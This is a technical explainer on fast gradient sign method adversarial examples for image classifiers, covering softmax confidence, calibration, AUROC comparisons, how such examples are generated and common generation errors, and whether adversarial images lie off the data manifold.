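# Fast gradient sign adversarial examples as a reference for model confidence

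## Confidence on familiar, confusing and unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence score for that label. Most are neural networks trained on many labelled examples. A hospital might act on a scan reading with a high score and pass one with a low score to a doctor, so researchers check whether the score drops when the network is likely to be wrong. They do this by comparing the network's outputs on several groups of inputs. One group often consists of images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to lower. A person can still recognise the altered image, but the network often mislabels it.

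Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced and named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter the network's answer, and found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixel values running from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with the single step of FGSM, which made large test sets easy to produce. The comparison here tests whether a network that misreads an image a person finds plain is as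 confident as it is on ordinary images, or whether its confidence falls towards its level on noise and on images of something else entirely.

### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K of a model with K classes into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

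The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Tripling the logits to 6, 3 and 0 keeps the classes in the same order but raises confidence from 0.67 to 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence errors to this exponential, since a modest change in the logits can change the probabilities greatly.

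The formula also has no option for "none of these". The probabilities always add up to 1, so a digit classifier assigns all of the probability to the ten digits even when the image shows a shirt. Its confidence in the most likely digit can't be lower than 0.1.

A model's confidence looks like a probability of being correct, but the softmax doesn't guarantee that it is one. In a calibrated model, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper attributes this partly to training, because more extreme probabilities can still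 lower the loss after a network labels nearly all its training images correctly. These results describe the networks of 2017, so a newer model's calibration needs to be measured separately.

Calibration is an average over inputs from one source, so even a model that is perfectly calibrated on that source can be confidently wrong on other inputs. For example, a digit model could be right on 98% of clean test digits, with an average confidence of 98%, and still misread every image in some other group at 98% confidence.

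An adversarial attack can make a model confident in a wrong class. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that an attack works by lowering the probability of the current class or raising that of another. Because the probabilities must sum to one, this usually also concentrates them on a wrong class.

A network can also be highly confident on unfamiliar inputs that no attacker designed. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters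 a region that it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. The proof covers almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. It does not apply directly to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. Still, when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise for a digit network, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was only 1.5.

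Much milder changes can also lead to confident errors. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) includes a rotated digit that a standard network misclassified with 99.95% confidence.

### The four groups

The usual test case is handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 784 pixels each. Suppose a test image is a clearly written 4.

| Group | Example | What a careful person would answer |
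|---|---|---|
| Clean | The 4 as it stands in the test set | 4 |
| FGSM | The same 4, with each pixel moved by at most 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, in the direction that raises the loss | 4 |
| Noisy | The same 4, with each pixel moved up or down by 0.25 at random (matched noise); or an image that is random throughout (pure noise) | 4 for matched noise; "there is no digit here" for pure noise |
| Out-of-distribution | A small grey picture of a shirt | "That is not a digit" |

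A good model should be both right and confident on the clean group, and it normally is. The digit network of Hein and colleagues had a test error of 0.51% and a mean confidence of 0.991.

The FGSM group looks quite different. At the step size in the table, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They say in a footnote that people read such images without difficulty. The whole interpretation of this group depends on that claim, which they did not test with readers.

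The noisy group contains two kinds of input that call for opposite levels of confidence. A 4 with matched noise added is still a 4, so a model has no good reason to lose much confidence. Pure noise contains nothing to recognise, so the ten probabilities should be roughly equal, but often they are not. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to a maxout network and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on those errors was 92.8%.

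An out-of-distribution input comes from a source or class that the training data did not contain. The network of Hein and colleagues had a mean confidence of 0.654 on clothing and 0.821 on handwritten letters. Both are lower than its confidence on clean digits but far above 0.1, which would mean it considered all ten digits equally likely. Its confidence on pure noise was only 0.463, about half the figure that Goodfellow and colleagues report. The two papers used different networks and different noise, which Hein and colleagues smoothed and kept within the pixel range. Confidence figures from separate papers therefore can't be compared directly, and a comparison needs to run all its groups through the same network.

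### Two reasons for doubt

Low confidence can be justified because an image is ambiguous between classes the model was trained on (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it resembles nothing in the model's training data (epistemic uncertainty). *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that "aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

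Aleatoric uncertainty covers randomness in how the data arise, such as wrong labels, and overlap between classes. Smith and Gal give the example of a stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. A thousand more such digits would not settle which one the writer meant, and the best available answer is an even split between the two. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about what produces the data, and more training data should reduce it. According to *JUCAL* (2026), someone who knew the exact class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities were split between several classes.

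Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, tested ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs separately. They trained networks on ordinary digits and deliberately ambiguous ones, and used pictures of clothing, which were absent from training, as the unfamiliar inputs. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the ambiguous digits come from a generative network, which encodes two digits as lists of numbers and decodes a point between them into an image that looks partly like each. The spread of the softmax probabilities was reliably high for the ambiguous digits. For clothing it could be high, low or anything in between, and it varied between networks trained on the same data. Low confidence is therefore not enough to tell whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar, and high confidence does not rule out that it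 is unfamiliar.

FGSM examples don't fit cleanly into either the confusing or the unfamiliar category. People would consistently label the altered 4 as a 4 rather than a 9, so it has little aleatoric uncertainty in the ordinary sense. It is not foreign in the way a shirt is, since it shows a digit that the network classified correctly before the change, but it does contain a faint pixel pattern that ordinary handwriting is very unlikely to produce.

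Some researchers treat that pattern as decisive and classify the examples under epistemic uncertainty. *AEGIS* (2026) does so for a detector it tests on FGSM and other attacks, and Smith and Gal work from the hypothesis that adversarial images lie away from the region natural images occupy. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial images are outside the training distribution.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than its wide use suggests. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty can change category depending on the model used to analyse it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have used the two terms for more than two quantities, and that this has made methods worse. *Position*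 (2025) describes a case in which the evidence has narrowed the plausible models to two that completely contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not due to chance and yet remains after any amount of data from the source the model will face, although a single observation obtained in another way would remove it. The proof does not concern adversarial examples, but FGSM may present a similar problem, because collecting more clean digits still provides no altered ones. It seems safer to treat the FGSM group as a separate case than to expect it to behave like ambiguous digits or clothing.

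### Comparing groups with AUROC

Average confidence is a poor way to compare two groups because a few extreme values can shift it and it shows little about how much the groups overlap. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret as the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Here the score is the model's confidence, and clean inputs should score higher than altered ones. An AUROC of 1 means that every clean input has a higher score than every altered one, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

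For small groups it is a matter of counting pairs. Let three clean digits have confidences 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and three altered ones 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. That makes nine pairs. The digits at 0.99 and 0.95 each beat all three altered inputs, and the one at 0.70 beats two. Eight wins out of nine give an AUROC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

If a stronger alteration leaves the second group at 0.999, 0.97 and 0.80, the clean digit at 0.99 is above two of these, the one at 0.95 is above one, and the one at 0.70 is above none. The clean digit therefore has the higher confidence in three of the nine pairs, which gives 0.33. The confidence score still carries information about which group an input belongs to, but it ranks the groups in the wrong order, because the altered inputs tend to get the higher confidence.

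AUROC depends only on how inputs rank by confidence, so it can be high even when the confidence is far too high in absolute terms. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit model gave uniform random noise an average confidence of 83%, but the AUROC against clean digits was still 0.99 because the model was even more confident on the clean digits.

AUROC values below 0.5 do occur in practice, at least for iterative attacks, which take many small gradient steps where FGSM takes one. Hein and colleagues applied 80 steps of one such attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), to their digit network. Mean confidence on the attacked digits was 0.999, slightly higher than on the clean digits, and the AUROC was 0.358. A threshold that accepted 95% of the clean digits accepted 99.2% of the attacked ones. The ranking can get much worse as the permitted change grows. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information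 Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023 for PGD with per-pixel limits of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 (0–1 scale), respectively.

Suppose the rule were reversed, so that unusually high confidence was the warning sign. For the digit network of Hein and colleagues, this would raise the AUROC on attacked digits from 0.358 to 0.642, but lower it on clothing from 0.972 to 0.028.

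## Making fast gradient sign examples

Researchers usually make a new set of FGSM examples for each network they test, because the method uses the network's gradient. They can reuse clean, noisy and out-of-distribution images across networks.

### Deriving the step

The loss J(θ, x, y) depends on the network's weights θ, the image x and its label y. For a softmax classifier, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class. This loss is zero when p_y is 1 and grows as p_y falls. FGSM keeps the weights fixed and changes only the image, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇x J. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if only that pixel became brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used to compute gradients during training, computes all the entries in one pass.

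Let η be the change to the image and g the gradient at the clean image. For a small change the loss is approximately linear:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_nη_n

FGSM makes this sum as large as possible while no pixel changes by more than ε. Each term involves a different pixel, so the best change to one pixel doesn't depend on the others. If g_i is positive, the best η_i is +ε, and if g_i is negative, it is −ε. A pixel with a gradient of exactly zero stays as it is. Together, these choices give the formula:

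x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

For example, if three pixels have gradient entries 0.5, −0.02 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1, the pixels change by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The approximation predicts that the loss rises by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.02 + 0.1) = 0.062. The second pixel changes by as much as the first but adds far less to the predicted rise.

The sign appears because the limit applies to each pixel separately. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) also derives the best change for other limits. If the limit applied instead to the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), the best change would be proportional to the gradient, and the pixels with the largest gradients would change most.

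For logistic regression, FGSM makes the most damaging change possible within the limit of ε per pixel. This model separates two classes with a single logit, z = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. The probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss on a positive image rises as z falls, and z is linear in the pixels, so the loss rises most when every pixel moves by ε against the sign of its weight, which is the change FGSM makes. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

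In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so the best direction at the clean image may not be the best one a distance ε away. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the linear term need not dominate for changes of ordinary size, but it did in their experiments. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed straight lines from clean images to adversarial ones made with a stronger attack. The logit of the wrong class changed almost linearly along these lines, with a correlation above 0.9. The linear approximation is therefore good enough for the fast gradient sign method to fool many networks, but it doesn't guarantee a wrong answer on any particular image.

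### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of FGSM to the number of pixels in an image. If a linear model has n weights with average absolute value m, the step shifts its logit by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by ε.

A toy logistic regression model shows the effect. It takes 784 pixels, as in an MNIST digit, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. On one clean image of the positive class, its logit is +2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. With ε = 0.1, the change to each pixel lowers the logit by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 784 changes together lower it by 3.92. The logit becomes −1.92, and the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.87, almost as high as the 0.88 it gave the right one. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out.

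In the toy classifier, the direction is exact even though the predicted loss is not. The linear approximation at the clean image predicts that the loss will rise by 0.47, but it actually rises by 1.93 because the loss curves upwards as the model moves towards the wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about whether images with more pixels are more vulnerable. If the toy image had four times as many pixels and the weights stayed at 0.05, the shift would also be four times larger, 15.68, as Goodfellow and colleagues' formula implies. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the clean logit would grow too, from 2 to 8 if there is no constant term, so the ratio of the shift to the logit would not change. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 and at 200 × 200 pixels. Fooling the classifier on 99% of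 the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct the formula differently. Networks usually start training with weights proportional in size to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so four times as many pixels would halve the toy weights and double the shift, to 7.84. They prove this square-root growth for a wide range of networks before training. In experiments, they found that it persisted after training, though stronger regularisation weakened it. This disagreement does not affect the arithmetic for any one classifier, which is all FGSM uses.

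Another of Tanay and Griffin's objections matters more for a confidence test. They describe two classes of image that differ only in whether the right half is black or white. A linear classifier learns to look at that half, and a step large enough to reach the classifier's boundary turns it grey, so a person would also be unsure of the class. They also argue that the changes that fool linear models on 3s and 7s are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. An FGSM change can therefore contain real evidence for another class, so the assumption that people would still give the original label needs checking for each model and step size.

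### Choices in making the examples

The first choice is ε, which is hard to interpret without the pixel scale. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses pixel values from 0 to 255, so its ε of 16 is about 0.063 on a 0–1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for digits on a 0–1 scale. They used 0.1 for small colour photographs, but they had preprocessed these to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range.

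The step also has to leave the image recognisable. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so rounding each pixel would restore the original digit at ε = 0.25 but might not at 0.5. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested FGSM on photographs with steps from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy roughly halved at the smallest steps, stayed about level up to 32 and then fell to almost zero at 128, where people could not recognise the images either. Their other experiments used steps of 16 or less.

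Adding ε to a white pixel or subtracting it from a black one gives a value outside the valid range for an image. Implementations usually clip such values back to the nearest limit, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Clipping can weaken the step considerably on MNIST because many pixels are already at a limit. If it cancelled the change to half of the toy classifier's pixels, the logit would fall by only 1.96, to +0.04, and the model would still be right, with a confidence of 0.51. Results with and without clipping are therefore not comparable. Saving the image as whole numbers from 0 to 255 changes it again, although Carlini and Wagner say this rarely affects the success of FGSM at ε = 0.1.

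The formula also needs a label, which can be the true one or the one the model predicts. If the model classifies the clean image correctly, the two labels are the same and give the same FGSM example. If it misclassifies the image, using the true label moves the prediction further from the right answer, while using the predicted label moves it away from the mistake and may correct it. Many studies avoid this problem by counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

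An untargeted step raises the loss for the current label and leaves the choice of wrong class to the model. A targeted step lowers the loss for a chosen class t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇x J(θ, x, t))

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted step may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. A researcher who wants a more serious error can target the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) finds the untargeted step stronger than targeted ones on a normally trained network. Kurakin and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction on ImageNet, with errors on 63–69% of images for the untargeted step and 69–73% for the step toward the least likely class.

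Those figures count any wrong answer as a success. A targeted step is much less likely to produce its target class. When Carlini and Wagner tried many values of ε for each image with a randomly chosen target, the step reached the target for 42% of digits and only 2% of ImageNet photographs. The untargeted step is simpler for a confidence test because the comparison can use any wrong answer.

The gradient can come from the model under test or from another model. Examples often transfer between models, but they are weaker on models they weren't made for. At ε = 16 of 255, Kurakin and colleagues found that one ImageNet network misclassified 65% of the FGSM examples made with its own gradient, while three other networks misclassified 45–53% of the same images. Confidence can change too. Suppose the gradient comes from a second model whose weights match the toy classifier's in sign for 90% of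 the pixels. The other 10% then move in the wrong direction, and the shift shrinks from 3.92 to 3.14. The toy classifier is still wrong, but its confidence in the wrong class falls from 0.87 to 0.76. A model can therefore look less overconfident just because the examples were made with another model's gradient.

Some models give different probabilities each time they run. This happens when researchers leave dropout, which switches off random units during training, on at test time. Some do this and average the probabilities from many runs, but the gradient from one run is for only one random version of the network. Similarly, an ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and the gradient from one network is for only that member.

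In both cases, the attack should use the same average that produces the confidence score. It should average the probability of the label over all runs or members, take the negative logarithm, compute its gradient and only then take the sign. This gradient is a weighted average of the members' own gradients, with weights proportional to the probability each member gives the label. If two members give it 0.9 and 0.1, the first has nine times the weight of the second, which already misclassifies the image.

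Goodfellow and colleagues tested this difference on an ensemble of twelve networks that classify digits. Examples aimed at the whole ensemble produced an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 87.9% for examples aimed at one member. The gap in accuracy is small, but the effect on confidence may be larger, since the average prediction is less extreme when members disagree.

### How generation goes wrong

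A faulty set of FGSM examples can make a model look robust. One cause is label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues discovered in networks trained on FGSM examples. Such a network can learn to recognise the regular pattern the method adds. The pattern depends on the true label, so recognising it helps the network predict that label.

Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of FGSM examples at ε = 8 of 255, so at least 12 in every 100 images must have gone from wrong to right. When they trained and tested a network with steps towards the least likely class instead, its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on altered ones. Higher accuracy on FGSM examples than on clean images is the clearest sign of label leaking, but smaller leaks can stay hidden. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit network that Goodfellow and colleagues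 had trained on FGSM examples and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed them because the attack caused many more errors than it corrected.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label in place of the true one. This can't fully solve the problem, because both labels give the same example whenever the clean prediction is correct. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports leaking without true labels, and argues that it follows naturally from training on one-step examples, since the step can then lower the loss slightly instead of raising it. Kurakin and colleagues found no leaking with iterative attacks, so an iterative attack is a useful check on any network trained on FGSM examples. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an alternative that takes less computation. It moves the image slightly in a random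 direction before computing the gradient, which may avoid a misleading gradient at the clean image.

Vanishing gradients cause a different failure. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny entry works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to exactly zero, which leaves the pixel unchanged. For example, multiplying the toy classifier's weights and constant by 100 doesn't change its decisions, but the clean logit becomes 200 and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. A standard 32-bit number can't represent a positive value that small, so the gradient becomes zero and FGSM returns the clean image. The correct step would have moved the logit from 200 to −192 and fooled the model.

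Carlini and Wagner found this problem in defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to cut the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the logits about 100 times larger, and most gradients became zero. Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the logits instead of the softmax probabilities, succeeded on every image they tried. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax repaired one older attack but not FGSM, and they could not explain why FGSM still failed. Researchers who rescale the logits therefore need to check the resulting examples. If many pixels are unchanged, or the FGSM group has exactly the same confidence as the clean group, the gradient has probably vanished.

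A third mistake is to apply ε after normalisation. Many programs subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the image enters the network. If the standard deviation is 0.31, a step of 0.1 in the normalised image changes the original pixels by only 0.031. The toy classifier's logit would then fall to about 0.78, and the model would stay correct with a confidence of 0.69. Clipping the normalised image to 0–1 can instead change pixels too much. With a mean of 0.13, a black pixel has a normalised value of −0.42, and clipping it to zero changes the original pixel by 0.13, more than the permitted 0.1. Converting the finished examples back to the original scale and measuring the largest change reveals both errors.

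Leaving out the sign function has a similar effect to using a very small ε. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) gives the FGSM formula without the sign function. Using that formula would change each pixel of the toy image by 0.0006 instead of 0.1, and would lower the image's logit only from 2 to 1.98.

### Procedure and reporting

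For an ordinary test, the procedure is short:

1. Run the model on the clean images in the same mode that will produce the confidence scores, and record its predictions.
2. Choose ε on the original pixel scale. Include zero, which should reproduce the clean results exactly.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the original image, with normalisation as part of the model, and use the predicted label. For dropout or an ensemble, use the averaged probabilities.
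4. Add ε times the sign of the gradient, and clip the result to the pixel range.
5. Check that no pixel has moved by more than ε, that few have failed to move except through clipping, and that the loss has risen on most images. Look at a sample to confirm that the original class is still clear.
6. Measure confidence on all the FGSM examples, and separately on the successful ones, those that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

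Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the attack, its settings, the software version, the preprocessing and the model type. The software version matters because a corrected bug can change the results. For a confidence test, readers also need the pixel scale, the clipping rule, the label, the model that supplied the gradient and the number of runs behind any average. A report should give the clean accuracy and the share of successful examples alongside the confidence figures. If only 65% of the examples succeed, an average over those alone leaves out the 35% on which the attack failed or the model was already wrong.

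## Whether the examples count as in-distribution

The right level of confidence on an FGSM example depends on whether the example is in-distribution, meaning the kind of input that training prepared the model for. An image can be in-distribution in at least three senses. It can be close to a real image in pixel distance, show a class that people recognise, or be probable under the process that produced the data. FGSM examples with a small step size are in-distribution in the first two senses. Researchers disagree about the third, although much of their disagreement is about why the examples mislead networks rather than whether they are in-distribution.

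### Three senses of the term

FGSM examples stay close to real images in per-pixel distance, since no pixel moves by more than ε. The same change is larger in Euclidean distance. If all 784 pixels of a digit move by 0.25, the Euclidean distance is 0.25 × √784 = 7, the most that the per-pixel limit allows. Before clipping, matched noise is just as far from the clean image by either measure, so distance from the clean image can't explain why a network treats the two groups so differently.

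A test based on human judgement allows larger changes. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, applied FGSM to MNIST digits with steps from 0 to 0.5, and their 7 still looks like a 7 at a step of 0.2. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an iterative attack on 60 × 60 drawings of curves and measured each change by its Euclidean length. They describe changes shorter than 0.15 as very hard to spot and changes longer than 0.30 as rather obvious. A person can notice grey speckle on a digit and still read it, so even an obvious change may leave the class clear. An image fails this test only if the change hides the original class or adds visible evidence for another, a possibility Tanay and Griffin raised.

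The third sense concerns the source of the data. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values, but only a few features vary freely, such as slant, stroke thickness and loop shape. Most combinations of 784 values look like nothing anyone would write. Many researchers therefore assume that natural images occupy a thin region of the input space, called the data manifold. An image can be improbable because it lies in a sparse part of the manifold, as a very badly written 4 does, or because it lies off the manifold.

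Under a strict reading, nearly every FGSM digit is off the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) that some background pixels have the same value in all the handwritten digits they studied, so an image that changes them has zero probability. FGSM would normally change such pixels, leaving grey specks in corners where no training digit has ink.

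However, the strict reading depends on how narrowly one defines the process. Dust on a scanner would leave specks too, and few people would say that the scan no longer showed a digit. Kindermans and Staats similarly argue that lenses and compression leave traces in photographs, so it is extremely hard to decide whether a given photograph is on the manifold. They add that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to a single image, and ask instead whether the change moved the image off the manifold. As a group, though, adversarial examples must come from a different distribution than the test data, because networks make far more errors on them.

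### Evidence that the examples leave the manifold

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reason that an adversarial change must push an image off the manifold, because moving along the manifold can change the image's true class and an adversarial change does not. They treat this as an assumption. It doesn't strictly follow, because many movements along the manifold also preserve the class, such as thickening the stroke of a 4.

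Feinman and colleagues describe three places where an altered image could end up if it leaves the manifold. It could be far from the natural images of the class that the network now predicts. It could also be near those images, either well inside the network's region for that class or close to the boundary with the original class. Measuring distance from the training data would easily reveal an image in the first position, but might miss one in the other two.

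Li and Gal measured uncertainty with Bayesian neural networks, which represent many plausible sets of weights instead of one. They approximated these networks by averaging ten runs with dropout switched on. Such networks should become less certain far from their training data. Their predictive entropy, which measures how spread out the predicted class probabilities are, increased as the FGSM step grew. An ordinary network with the same architecture made confident errors. Li and Gal conclude that the results suggest the images lie outside the training distribution.

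The model's uncertainty is weak evidence here of whether the images lie off the data manifold. A researcher who inferred their location from uncertainty, then used the same images to test whether uncertainty rises off the manifold, would be reasoning in a circle. Li and Gal also note that some attacks keep images near the manifold by making the change as small as possible.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) avoided this circularity by measuring probability with a separate model. They trained a PixelCNN on clean images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. A PixelCNN is a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it, and multiplying these estimates gives a probability for the whole image. The PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier under attack.

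They then altered test images by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, about 3% of the range, using random noise, FGSM and three other attacks. To decide whether an image was unusual, they compared its probability with those of the N training images:

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

T is the number of training images that are no more probable than the new image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image less probable than all of them would get a p-value of 1/50,001, or about 0.00002. If new images come from the same distribution as the training images, their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

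The p-values were spread almost evenly for clean test images but not for altered ones. The difference was especially clear for random noise, FGSM and an iterative attack, which all changed the images more than the other two attacks did. People could barely see any of the changes, so an image can be close to a real one and easy to recognise but still very improbable.

Stutz and colleagues measured distance from the manifold instead of probability. They built a dataset, FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Because a known program generates every image, the manifold is known exactly. For each adversarial image, they searched for the transformation of the same letter and typeface that gave the closest image on the manifold. The closest image was almost always the original test image, which means the attack had moved it almost perpendicularly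 away from the manifold, by a distance about equal to the size of the adversarial change.

Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST. Its manifold is unknown, so they approximated it near each test image with a flat surface through the image and 50 of its nearest neighbours. They used iterative attacks with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, not FGSM, but they also give a theoretical argument about gradients. A well-trained network has near-zero loss everywhere on the manifold, so moving along the manifold barely changes the loss. The gradient points in the direction of fastest increase, so it must point away from the manifold.

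The argument does not transfer perfectly to FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient is (1, 0.1), and the manifold runs in the perpendicular direction (0.1, −1). FGSM moves both pixels by +ε, and almost two-thirds of the length of that step lies along the manifold. The effect should be much smaller in a real image because the manifold spans so few of the available directions. The transformations in FONTS have six parameters, while each image has 784 pixels. A random step would typically have only √(6/784), or about 9%, of its length along a flat six-dimensional surface.

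The same arithmetic weakens the result as an explanation of adversarial errors. If an image were altered randomly, its distance from that surface would be about 99.6% of the length of the change, so random noise also moves images off the manifold almost perpendicularly. The measurements are good evidence that adversarial images lie off the manifold, but they don't show what distinguishes those images from noisy ones.

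Kindermans and Staats tested the explanation more directly, on a task where they also knew the manifold. Their classifier had to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew each curve from a list of numbers and computed the correct label, so they could train on more than 66 million different images and check the label again after any change. On new curves the network was 98.75% accurate. An iterative attack on the pixels, with a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.15, cut this to 12.86%. They then attacked the list of numbers, which changes the curve but keeps the image on the manifold. The strongest of these attacks left the accuracy at 94.8%.

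They also widened the manifold by adding random noise with an expected length of 4.8 to the training images, so an adversarial change of length 0.15 stayed well within the region that the training data covered. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. So on this task, most of the attack's success depended on moving images outside the region that training had covered. Kindermans and Staats expect added noise to work less well on natural photographs, which have more pixels and less certain labels.

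### Why low probability does not explain the errors

An appendix to *PixelDefend* contains the strongest objection to a simple off-manifold explanation. Song and colleagues express probability in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value of an image. More bits mean a less probable image. CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0 bits per dimension. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the PixelCNN assigns an image at 4.5 a probability 2^4,608 times lower than one at 3.0.

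The PixelCNN scored only 175 of 10,000 clean test images above 4.5 bits. Adding random noise of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale raised that number to 9,874. Nearly all the noisy images were therefore highly improbable by the PixelCNN's measure, but the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. FGSM changes with the same limit reduced accuracy to 15%, so an explanation of the FGSM errors has to include the direction of the change as well as its effect on probability.

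Song and colleagues argue instead that robustness to noise comes from the way these networks happen to generalise, and that the training data do not guarantee it. They describe a classifier that behaves normally on images below 4.5 bits and gives a random label above that threshold. It would get about 90.6% of clean images right but only 11.0% of noisy ones. A test on clean images would hardly distinguish it from the original network, since very few clean images are above the threshold. A network can therefore misclassify low-probability images but does not necessarily do so, and an attacker can search for the directions in which it does.

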